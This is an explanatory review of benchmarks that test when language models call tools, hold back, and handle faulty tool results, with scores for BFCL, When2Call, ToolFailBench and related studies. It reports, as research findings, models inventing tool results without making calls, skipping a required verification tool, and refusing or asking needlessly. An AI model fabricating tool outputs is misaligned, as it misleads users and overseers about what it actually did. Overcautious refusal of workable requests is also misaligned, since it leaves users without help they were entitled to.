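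This method can attribute a change to one call among several, which a comparison of whole runs can't do. But it can undervalue a call that finds the first half of an answer, because the chosen option may change only after a later call finds the rest. It also misses any harm caused by having tools available before the first call, since both answers come from a run with tools.

### Spending a fixed number of calls

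To test affordability, Wu and colleagues told each model that it had a $10,000 budget for the whole set of questions and varied the price of a call. At $25 per call, for example, the budget covered 400 searches for the 500 Entity questions. The prompt gave the number of questions answered and calls made so far. One version also stated how many calls were left, while in the other the model had to calculate this.

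All the open models failed to keep to the budget when they had to work out the limit themselves, and stating it helped only partly. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS, while Gemma and Qwen3-30B-Instruct overspent even when a call cost more than $50. In a real product, the harness could refuse further calls, so overspending is easier to fix than a poor choice of questions.

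To score the models, Wu and colleagues kept only the first $K$ calls each one made and compared the gain with $G_K$. All the models fell short, but the comparison is harsh because the ideal policy has the utility of every question before it makes any calls, while a model gets one question at a time and can't tell whether a later question would be a better use of its last call. A fairer target would be a policy that also gets the questions one at a time.

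### Predicting need and utility

A model's internal activity may contain information about what it needs that its calls don't reflect. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the six open models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used the final layer's state at the last token of the question. One classifier predicted need, and another predicted whether the tool would improve the answer.

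They report AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows their figures averaged over the six models.

| Task | Need | Utility | Utility, with the tool's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| InVivoQuery | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BFCL | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

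Need was predictable above chance in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Utility was predictable in 10, or 12 with the tool's description. The paper describes utility as much harder to predict, which fits the results for Entity better than those for the other two tasks. Need was only moderately predictable here, whereas Sun and colleagues report scores of 0.89 to 0.96 on When2Tool, where the deliberate spread from easy to hard tasks probably makes need easier to detect. Cheng and colleagues could predict need better for arithmetic than for factual questions.

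Wu and colleagues then used the need classifier to decide which questions got a call. With calls allowed on 40% of the multiplication chains, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.82 this way and 0.66 with its own choices. The gain is large, but the baseline was weak: Qwen called the calculator on 97% of these questions, so its "first 40%" was close to a random selection. GPT-OSS is more selective on Entity, and there the classifier did slightly worse than the model's own choices at a 20% budget, scoring 0.66 against 0.68. Without a limit, the classifier raised GPT-OSS's score from 0.72 to 0.76, the same as forced search, but it searched on 72% of the questions instead of 30%.

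The paper sensibly explains that utility is harder to predict than need because need depends on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. Noise could be another reason, since a utility label compares two scores and picks up the errors in both, whereas a need label uses only one. If a search seems to have helped because GPT-4o happened to reject a true claim in the no-tool answer, the model's hidden state could not have predicted that. Averaging several runs and rounds of scoring before assigning the labels would show how much of the gap between need and utility remains.

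## Does the model hold back when no tool fits or information is missing?

Calling a tool that does not fit the request, or calling one when required information is missing, is wrong no matter what the model knows. An evaluator can therefore label the questions that test for these errors in advance, and does not need to run each model without tools first.

### BFCL's irrelevance and relevance tests

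*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that mostly checks the calls themselves, using a program that parses each one and examines its structure. The benchmark also has questions where the model should not call a tool. One asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only tool calculates body mass index.

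A model passes an irrelevance question if it makes no tool call. The test does not score what the model does instead, so for the triangle question, the correct answer "25 square metres", the wrong answer "30 square metres" and the reply "I have no tool for that" all pass.

In the relevance test, by contrast, at least one tool fits, and the model passes by making a call. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, lists 240 irrelevance questions, another 884 in the "live" set, which comes from real users, and only 16 relevance questions. The relevance questions don't count towards the final score, so a model that never calls a tool would get 100% for irrelevance and lose points only in the categories that require calls. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the irrelevance questions with simple BFCL questions that do need a call.

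### How much irrelevance counts

In the current version, 4, EvalScope gives irrelevance 10% of the overall score, under the name "hallucination". Agentic tasks (web search and memory) get 40%, multi-turn conversations 30%, and live and non-live calls 10% each. A personal guide to the benchmark, *bfcl guide*, quotes the same weights from BFCL's source code.

The leaderboard's own scores confirm them. GLM-4.6 has 77.50% for web search and 55.70% for memory, which average 66.60%. Its other scores are 68.00% for multi-turn conversations, 87.56% for non-live calls, 80.90% for live calls and 84.96% for irrelevance:

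$$0.4 \times 66.60 + 0.3 \times 68.00 + 0.1 \times (87.56 + 80.90 + 84.96) = 72.38$$

That is exactly its listed overall score. A model that improves by 10 points on irrelevance gains only one point overall, so the overall ranking is a poor measure of whether a model holds back when no tool fits.

BFCL also tests restraint in its multi-turn group, which includes conversations with a missing parameter or a missing tool. These count towards that group's 30% of the overall score, not towards irrelevance. Overall scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to the model, since the software counts any category the evaluator doesn't run as zero, according to the project's package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

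### Current scores

LLM Reference's *BFCL*, retrieved on October 26, 2026, reproduces scores from a leaderboard last updated on April 12. It gives irrelevance scores for twelve models, including these nine:

| Model | Irrelevance | Correct live calls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 89.10% | 59.44% | 51.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.34% | 78.68% | 59.06% |
| GLM-4.6 | 84.96% | 80.90% | 72.38% |
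| o3 | 83.98% | 73.21% | 63.05% |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 83.09% | 79.42% | 51.40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.43% | 78.46% | 69.57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.42% | 70.39% | 55.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.37% | 82.01% | 48.71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 67.00% | 76.02% | 56.73% |

Of the twelve models, GPT-5-nano has the highest irrelevance score and the lowest score for live calls, while Qwen3-32B has the highest score for live calls and the second-lowest for irrelevance. Small differences between models mean little, partly because o3 and DeepSeek received their tools in a written prompt while the others in the table used built-in function calling.

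None of these models is from autumn 2026. For some newer models, developers have published an overall BFCL score without the irrelevance part. Aleph Alpha, for example, reports 61.4 for its Kolibri-1.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* also ran BFCL's irrelevance test, and found average scores of 80.2% for top models and 62.5% for open ones. The paper's top models include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and its open models include the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The first figure is close to the leaderboard results, where the twelve models average 81.7%. The second represents older open models better than open models in general. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 are also open, and Nanbeige4-3B scores 83% with three billion parameters. The paper attributes irrelevant calls to weak reasoning, but doesn't test that explanation.

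### When2Call: four possible responses

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) scores what a model does when it doesn't call a tool. The model has four possible responses: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user a follow-up question, or say that it can't meet the request.

The benchmark's questions come from BFCL's live set, which another model, Mixtral 8x22B, sorted by what an answer requires. Questions that need current information, a database or a specialized tool were kept, and those a model could answer from public knowledge or with a calculator were dropped. A direct answer to any remaining question is therefore probably made up, and the benchmark always counts it as wrong. This makes the labels clear, but the benchmark cannot test for redundant calls, since every question is supposed to be one the model can't answer without a tool.

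Each question can then appear in three versions. Ross and colleagues mention a model that can look up student records when the user wants grades. With invented wording, and a tool that requires a student number and a school, the three versions could be:

| Version | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "Show me the record for student 4417 at Hillside School." | Call the tool |
| One parameter removed | "Show me the record for student 4417." | Ask which school |
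| No tool fits | "What grade did student 4417 at Hillside School get in chemistry?" | Say that it can't look up grades |

The model can choose from all four responses in each version. In the second version, the wrong responses would be a made-up description of the student, a tool call with a made-up school, and a claim that the request is impossible.

To make the second version, the researchers chose a required parameter from the tool's description and had Mixtral rewrite the question without it. They did this only for tools with at least two required parameters, because removing the only one leaves an empty question such as "What is the current stock price?" For the third version, they gave Mixtral the tool's description and asked it for a related question that the tool couldn't answer. These questions are harder than many of BFCL's irrelevance questions, where the tool often has nothing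 to do with the request.

The full test has 3,652 questions. The correct response is a tool call for 1,295 of them, a follow-up question for 1,062, and "unable to answer" for 1,295. In 258 cases, the model is given no tools, so any tool it calls is invented.

Ross and colleagues found problems in nine of the 50 generated "unable to answer" questions they checked, but none in 50 questions with a parameter removed. Three of the nine could be partly answered without a tool. Some questions inherited from BFCL can also be partly answered this way. For example, one asks for a forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone, and "moderate growth" is a vague but possible answer.

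### Two ways to score a response

The main scoring method pairs each question with four ready-made responses and calculates the probability the model assigns to each. The most probable response counts as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A second version of the accuracy score adjusts for length, since longer texts are less probable. The method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can reward a model for assigning high probability to a particular wording, and it doesn't work for closed models whose probabilities aren't available.

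For those, the researchers let the model write freely and had GPT-4-Turbo judge which of the four types each response was. To limit costs, they used 300 questions, 100 for each type of correct response. The judge only has to recognize a follow-up question or a refusal, which is easier than deciding whether it was appropriate.

### What models do instead of calling

The paper's full counts of right and wrong choices show very different habits. The percentages here come from those counts.

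| Model | Calls when it should | Asks when information is missing | Admits that no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 64% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 60% | 6% |
| xLAM 7B | 58% | 60% | 13% |

Llama chose the tool call on 95% of the questions with missing information. Its overall accuracy was 37.8%, and always calling a tool would have scored 35.5%.

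xLAM, which its developers trained for tool calling, shows why a pass for "no call" reveals so little. When no tool fitted, it chose something other than a call on 76% of the questions, which would be a respectable score under BFCL's rule. But it chose the right response on only 13%. On 44% it asked for more information, which wouldn't have helped, and on 19% it made up an answer.

Ross and colleagues also report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each response type, but it is harder to interpret. A direct answer is never right, so its F1 is zero, and the average includes that zero for any model that gives even one direct answer. Qwen 2.5 7B has a macro F1 of 32.0, but its average over the other three response types is 42.6. The paper lists Llama 3.1 70B's macro F1 as 37.8, but this seems to be its accuracy, entered by mistake, since the counts give a macro F1 of 17.6.

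Of the three closed models, GPT-4-Turbo was right on 64.3% of the 300 judged questions, GPT-4o on 61.3% and GPT-4o-mini on 54.2%. GPT-4-Turbo came first despite scoring only 35.6% on BFCL's irrelevance test, where GPT-4o scored 83.8%. The paper also says these models invent missing tools as often as the open ones do. That comparison is weak because only 18 of the 300 questions came without tools.

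### Missing information in newer models

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran When2Call on six newer open models in *To Call or Not to Call*, a separate study from Wu and colleagues' paper of the same title. In one example, a user makes a Spotify request without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the tool when it should have asked for both.

| Model | Right when a call is needed | Right when no call is needed | Overall |
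|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% | 37.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 37.6% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2% | 5.6% | 57.1% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91.7% | 34.7% | 66.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0% | 41.7% | 69.3% |

The overall scores fit only if the "no call" questions are the 1,062 with missing information, though the paper isn't explicit about this. A model that always called a tool would then score about 55%, and the two Gemma models score barely higher. The other four do better but still get most of the missing-information questions wrong. All six models are small, and larger ones may do better.

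### Good calls and restraint are separate

Ross and colleagues built When2Call from version 2 of BFCL. When they tested models on that version of BFCL, the models best at calling tools weren't always the ones that held back most.

| Model | Correct live calls | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 36.5% |
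| xLAM 7B | 58.3% | 79.8% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 74.7% | 75.2% |

Llama 3.1 70B made more correct calls than xLAM 7B but scored less than half as much on irrelevance questions, where no tool fits. Within the Llama family, larger models were better at calling tools and worse at holding back. The smallest Llama model may have held back partly by accident, since a model that can't write a valid call will pass some irrelevance questions by default. xLAM 8x22B did well on both tests, so a model can be good at calling tools and still hold back when none fits.

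*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) found the same split when it compared six models as assistants for explaining medical predictions. Kimi came last on every measure except unnecessary calls, making none on questions that needed no tool. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma had the highest joint accuracy (89.8%) and an unnecessary call rate of only 2.3%.

### Training a model to hold back

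Ross and colleagues then trained two small models, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 4B and 8B, to see if training could reduce unwarranted tool calls without losing correct ones. The baseline models were trained on existing tool-calling data. A second pair was also trained on correct responses to When2Call-style questions, using ordinary supervised training.

The researchers trained a third pair of models from the baseline using preference training, which shows a model a right and a wrong response to the same question and rewards it for preferring the right one. Half of the response pairs came from When2Call-style questions. In the other half, the right response was a correct tool call and the wrong one was a copy with a parameter missing or a value changed. The researchers added this half to protect the models' ability to call tools.

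| Model and training | Correct live calls (BFCL) | Irrelevance (BFCL) | When2Call accuracy, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 57.9% | 41.1% | 47.8% |
| 4B supervised | 51.7% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| 4B preference | 54.0% | 77.4% | 69.1% |
| 8B baseline | 62.2% | 36.3% | 49.1% |
| 8B supervised | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| 8B preference | 62.5% | 78.1% | 70.0% |

Supervised training raised the 4B model's irrelevance score by 26 points but lowered its score on correct calls by 6. Preference training raised the irrelevance score more and lowered the correct-call score less, and it apparently didn't lower the 8B model's correct-call score at all.

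Preference training looks like the better method here, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The preference data included thousands of examples of good and bad calls, which may explain some of the advantage.

The When2Call counts are also less favorable to the 8B model than its BFCL score. On questions that needed a call, the baseline chose to call 97% of the time and the preference-trained model only 77%. The preference-trained model may be calling less often but filling in the arguments better, which would leave its BFCL score unchanged. Or the multiple-choice method may be misleading, since training taught the model its own ways of asking and declining, which could distort its choice among the ready-made responses.

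Ross and colleagues found signs of the second problem. The same model's F1 was 52.4 on multiple choice and 66.1 when GPT-4-Turbo classified its written responses. They recommend using GPT-4-Turbo as a judge for models trained this way. Part of the gap may come from the score of zero for direct answers, which a model avoids if it never answers directly.

### Telling cases apart or just calling less

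A model can become more restrained by getting better at recognizing when a call is wrong, or by calling less often overall. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, when equal weight is given to questions that need a call and questions that don't. But Gemma rarely calls a tool, even when it should, and Phi calls one on most questions, including many where it shouldn't.

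To separate the two, they use measures from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let $H$ be the share of questions needing a call on which the model calls, and $F$ the share of the other questions on which it calls. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

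A higher $d'$ means the model better distinguishes the two kinds of question. A positive $c$ means it is biased against calling a tool, and a negative $c$ means it is biased toward calling one.

These formulas give a different view of the training experiment. The table applies them to the When2Call counts for the 8B model.

| 8B model | Calls when it should | Calls when it shouldn't | $d'$ | $c$ |
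|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97% | 54% | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Supervised | 88% | 24% | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Preference | 77% | 15% | 1.7 | +0.1 |

By this measure, neither kind of training made the model noticeably better at telling when to call a tool. Both mostly made it less likely to call one, which still helped because the baseline called a tool on more than half of the questions where it shouldn't have. Training also improved what the model did when it didn't call a tool. The share of "unable to answer" questions it got right rose from 17% to 40% with supervised training and to 66% with preference training. The $d'$ figures depend on the multiple-choice method, so any distortion in the choices affects them too.

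How readily a model calls tools is also easy to change without training. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence telling Ministral 3 8B to ask when details were missing, its accuracy on questions that needed no call rose from 42% to 87%, but its accuracy on questions that needed one fell from 92% to 36%.

A model's call rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will behave with other tools and another prompt. Dong and colleagues built their own test, with questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. Across 18 open models, those that were better at telling cases apart on this test also tended to be better at it on When2Call and BFCL. Reluctance to call tools on this test did not correlate with reluctance on When2Call (−0.01). It did correlate with reluctance on BFCL (0.51), but that result rests on three models.

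*AgentAbstain* (2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should carry out one task and abstain on the other, and the main measure scores the two together. A model that always acts or always abstains should fail one task in every pair. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to abstain appears only after the model has started using its tools, a situation that BFCL's irrelevance questions and When2Call don't cover.

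## How can a wrong decision be told apart from wrong use?

To tell a wrong decision from wrong use, an evaluator has to find the step where the model went wrong. Benchmarks divide the steps differently, so two error counts with similar names may measure different things.

### Errors in the order they occur

Using a tool involves deciding whether to call one, choosing which one, filling in the arguments, reading the result and stopping. An error in the first step is a wrong decision, and errors in the next three are wrong use. Errors in stopping are harder to classify, because each extra call is also a new decision to call a tool.

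The table fits three published schemes into this order. Ning and colleagues sorted a sample of WTU-Eval's failures into five types, and Soni's ToolFailBench has four. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, use only two types, selection errors and argument errors.

| Step | Errors | WTU-Eval | ToolFailBench | Noorain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
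| Decision | Missed or unnecessary call | Incorrect or unnecessary invocation | Tool-Skip, Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Selection (missed calls only) |
| Choice of tool | Wrong, invented or blank tool name | Incorrect or unnecessary invocation, null content | Tool-Skip | Selection |
| Arguments | Missing, malformed or wrong values | Repeated invalid call | – | Argument |
| Reading the result | Result ignored, misread or embellished | Correct tool but no reasoning | Result-Ignore, Output-Fabrication | – |
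| Stopping | Calling without end, or finishing too early | Endless retry, repeated invalid call | – | – |

WTU-Eval's first error type covers both "incorrect" and "unnecessary" calls, so readers can't tell from its count whether the model should have answered directly or picked another tool. The scheme has no error type for a missed call, which appears only as a wrong answer.

WTU-Eval's error type for repeated invalid calls, "Call Invalid Tool Repeatedly After Reminding", has a misleading name, because the tool in its example is valid. A model has to add 14 red plums and 4 green plums. It sensibly picks the calculator but sends it "14 (red plums) + 4 (green plums)", which the calculator can't parse. The model then reasons that it should separate the red plums from the green ones, but sends exactly the same text again. It made an argument error and then failed to act on the error message.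 The call may also have been redundant, since many models can add 14 and 4 unaided, but WTU-Eval can't detect that because it labels the whole dataset as needing a tool.

The schemes also disagree about missed calls. Noorain and colleagues count an omitted tool as a selection error, as do *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) and the guide for human annotators in *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use on real servers. Under these schemes, a model that rarely calls tools can have a high rate of selection errors. ToolFailBench does the reverse. Its judge models label a call to the wrong tool as Tool-Skip, so a model that calls the wrong tools can have a high rate of skipped tools.

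When a model invents a tool result without calling the tool, the error can look like a misreading of a real result. An evaluator needs the log to recognize it as a missed call. Two small models that Soni tested, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, gave plausible values that they attributed to a tool, although the log contained no executed calls. For mistral-7b, the software that reads the calls may have contributed partly to the problem. *AgentAbstain* describes a similar case in which Gemini 3 Flash made up a result without calling a verification tool that its instructions required.

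Identifying the step that failed matters because fixing a different one may achieve little. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* reports a test in which five agents were offered only the correct tools for 427 MCP-Atlas tasks. This removed most opportunities to choose badly but led to only modest gains. Many agents still failed to continue the work, fill in requests properly or use the evidence they received.

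The mix of errors also depends on the test. In Noorain and colleagues' experiment, all 389 errors that followed a correct history were selection errors. The model had to apply a rule about odd and even numbers to choose the next tool, but it only had to copy a number from the previous result to fill in the argument. A test with simple tool choices and complicated arguments could easily produce mostly argument errors.

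### How ToolFailBench separates the steps

ToolFailBench separates the decision to call a tool from the use of its result by controlling what the tool returns. It has 200 tasks in each of five fields: finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these 1,000 tasks, 750 need a tool and 250 are control questions. On the tasks that need a tool, a mock tool returns a value that differs from the model's likely guess. For example, a share-price tool returns $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. If the model calls the tool and then answers $180, it has ignored the result.

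Each task has two steps. In the first, the model sees the question and nine tools and decides whether to make a call. If it makes a valid one, the harness supplies the prepared result. In the second, the harness blocks further calls and the model writes its answer. This makes the two steps easy to separate, but the model can't repeat a suspicious call or check the value with another tool.

A rule-based program and two judge models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each label the response. The majority label wins, and the program's label decides three-way ties. Soni turns the labels into six rates:

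| Rate | Questions | Share on which the model... |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Tool-Use | 750 needing a tool | calls the expected tool and uses its result faithfully |
| Tool-Skip | 750 needing a tool | makes no valid call to the expected tool |
| Result-Ignore | 750 needing a tool | calls the tool but doesn't use its result |
| Output-Fabrication | 750 needing a tool | calls the tool but adds invented data |
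| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | 250 controls | calls any tool |
| Control Accuracy | 250 controls | answers correctly without a call |

The first four add up to 100%. The main results cover 19 models, including these seven:

| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary call | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% | 97.18% |
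| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0.00% | 97.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% | 98.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28% | 28.53% | 5.11% | 1.08% | 0.00% | 95.16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% | 8.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% | 0.00% |

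Grok-4.3 has the highest Clean Tool-Use Rate, though its small lead over the next two models could be chance. Soni designed ToolFailBench mainly to study what models do after a call, but on the questions that needed a tool, the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models was Tool-Skip. *GuardianAgentBench*, a benchmark of 580 scenarios, similarly found that stronger models tended to miss required calls, while weaker ones chose the wrong tools and called too often. Some skips may be reasonable, since ToolFailBench also counts refusals, and presumably clarifying questions, as skips.

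The Result-Ignore Rate divides by all 750 questions, so a model that skips more calls has fewer chances to ignore a result. By this measure, GPT-5.4-Mini looks slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B (5.48% against 5.11%). Dividing only by the questions where each model didn't skip the call reverses the order, with 6.4% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 7.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### What the control scores measure

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about the same size, but their control accuracy differs by 89 points. Unnecessary calls account for about 78 of those points, and wrong direct answers account for the other 11. When Llama answered a control question without a call, it was wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 2% for Qwen. Llama's error rate is surprisingly high for questions such as how dollar-cost averaging works, and it may point to a formatting problem.

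The other 17 models made unnecessary calls on at most 1.61% of the controls. This is weak evidence that they can judge when they need a tool, because the finance prompt includes instructions to call a tool for specific values and to answer conceptual questions directly. It also lists typical wordings, such as "Explain X" and "how does X work", so a model can pass by recognizing them.

The raters agreed least on unnecessary calls, with an agreement score of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Soni attributes this to the label being rare, which can produce a low score even when raters usually agree, as they did here in 95% of cases. Still, the label depends only on whether the log contains a call, so even 5% disagreement is odd.

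The benchmark also has no label for wrong arguments in a tool call. If a model requests the wrong company's share price and accurately reports the result, the Qwen judge should label this "correct", because its instructions tell it to check only the tool's name and how the answer uses the result.

Models seemed to ignore tool results far more often in finance than in cybersecurity. Excluding the two Llamas, the median Result-Ignore Rate across the other 17 models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models use remembered prices and ratios instead of the tool's values. But these medians come from the rule-based program alone, which can mark a faithful answer as wrong if the answer doesn't copy the expected text exactly. Finance answers contain many numbers that a model can round or reformat, and the raters agreed less on finance than on any other field. Some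 of the gap may therefore come from scoring errors.

### When should a model doubt a tool?

ToolFailBench treats every departure from the tool's result as an error. Under its finance prompt, "the tool return is ground truth", even when it contradicts what the model remembers. A model may add that a value looks odd, but it gets no credit for this. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model that trusts a tool for good reasons from one that would report whatever the tool returned.

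Whether the model should trust the tool depends on which is more reliable for the question at hand. Let $r$ be the chance that the tool is right and $m$ the chance that the model's own answer is right, and suppose their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the odds that the tool is the one that is right are

$$r(1-m) : m(1-r)$$

These odds favour the tool exactly when $r > m$. If a tool is right 99% of the time and the model's memory of today's share price is right 5% of the time, the odds are about 1,900 to 1 for the tool. For a simple sum that the model gets right 99.9% of the time, the odds are about 10 to 1 against the same tool. ToolFailBench's rule suits the first case but would encourage the wrong behaviour in the second.

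Other benchmarks return faulty results on purpose. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early example, tested whether models noticed a calculator silently giving wrong answers. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models with 31 mathematics problems, corrupting at most one result per attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 100% with correct results to 72.4% with corrupted ones, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100% to 81.5%. The problems were easy enough to solve mentally, so many of the calls were probably redundant and did harm only because the tool was faulty.

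Both models returned to 100% when the harness made them reconsider before submitting. In one case, Sonnet had to evaluate $2x^2 - 2$ at $x = 3$ and the tool returned 88/5. Sonnet worked out that the answer should be 16, repeated the call and got 16. Recovery was easier than it would be with a permanently broken tool, because repeating a call could fix the error. In 11 of the 55 corrupted attempts with reconsideration, the model got the right value just by repeating the identical call. Each model wrongly rejected a correct result on only one of 31 problems.

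False alarms like that one need to be counted, because a model that doubts every result will catch every fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put one fault into longer tasks and had a judge model decide whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The six models tested were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The last column gives $d'$, the measure from the previous section, with a problem reported when there was no fault counted as a false alarm.

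| What the tool returned | Agent reported a problem | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% | 2.0 |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 0.8 |
| A correct result | 26.8% | – |

The agents caught 58.8% of silent faults, but they also reported problems with more than a quarter of correct results. The measure misses agents that noticed a fault but didn't mention it. It also doesn't show whether noticing led to a better outcome. Extended-reasoning versions of the models noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions and changed their next action more often, but how often they recovered did not clearly differ.

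In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) record separately whether an agent doing data analysis notices a problem, makes a fresh check, recovers the right answer or adopts the wrong one. On 34 numerical tasks in the LangGraph framework, success fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 100% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among runs that received a corrupted result, GPT-5.4-mini adopted it without noticing a problem or checking in 79%, and Claude did so in 26%. Tao and Yin count adoption after a check separately because the check may also return bad data.

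A model can respond correctly to a fault without giving an answer. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for retrying after a temporary fault, switching tools after a permanent one, or stopping gracefully if no alternative exists. With a temporary silent fault, success fell from 77.00% to 5.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 71.25% to 6.75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that warned about failures raised these scores to 27.75% and 43.25%, and lowered success without faults by less than three points. But in Kraishan's experiment, an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, so the effect of such prompts seems to depend on the wording or the model.

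The absolute scores from Zhu and colleagues need some caution. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) identifies a flaw in their harness. When a model wrote several calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept them all in the conversation, so the model could proceed as if the others had run too.

Some faults should be obvious from the tool's result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) includes a bank-balance request that returns the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!", which gives the model no balance to report. If the model invents one, it has misread the result, even though its call was correct.

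Scoring only the final answer gives a model no credit for recognizing that it lacks the tools it needs. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed needed tools and asked models whether they had the right ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the problem in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in 6%, but their success rates were similar, at 25% and 28%.

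Models can also trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited over 32,000 mathematics solutions and found that the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result in 40% to 60% of the wrong ones. In more than half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. A fair test of trust therefore needs to present the same questions with both correct and faulty tool results, and report separately how often the model rejects each.

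### One trace with two errors

A single trace (the record of one attempt) can contain both a wrong decision and wrong use. In an example from Ning and colleagues, a passage gives the weight of a quarter pounder as 120.5 grams, which is more than the 113.4 grams in a quarter of a pound. The passage was enough to answer the question, but ChatGPT called a calculator, gave it the wrong arguments and reached a wrong answer.

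An evaluator could count this trace in three ways. Counting the first error gives one unnecessary call and no argument errors. Counting every error gives one of each. The third option is to count the decisive error, which *CORRECT* (2025) defines as the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. In symbols, if $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\tau_{k}$ is the trace $\tau$ with step $k$ corrected, it is

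$$\min\{k : R(\tau) = 0 \text{ and } R(\tau_{k}) = 1\}$$

Here, correcting either step should give the right answer, so the earlier one, the unnecessary call, is decisive.

First and decisive errors differ when the first one did no harm. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 wrong answers:

- 40 come from traces like ChatGPT's, with an unnecessary call that has bad arguments.
- 20 come from traces with a harmless unnecessary search, followed by a necessary calculation with bad arguments.
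- 40 come from traces whose only error is bad arguments in a necessary call.

Suppose also that good arguments would always have led to the right answer, and that the model would have answered the first 40 correctly without a call.

| Counting rule | Wrong decisions | Argument errors |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 60 | 40 |
| Decisive error | 40 | 60 |
| Every error | 60 | 100 |

Under the first rule, the model's main problem is deciding when to call a tool, and under the other two it is filling in arguments. Fixing all the arguments would correct all 100 answers, while fixing all the decisions would correct only 40. Counting every error comes closest to showing this, but it doesn't show that 20 of the wrong decisions did not harm the answer.

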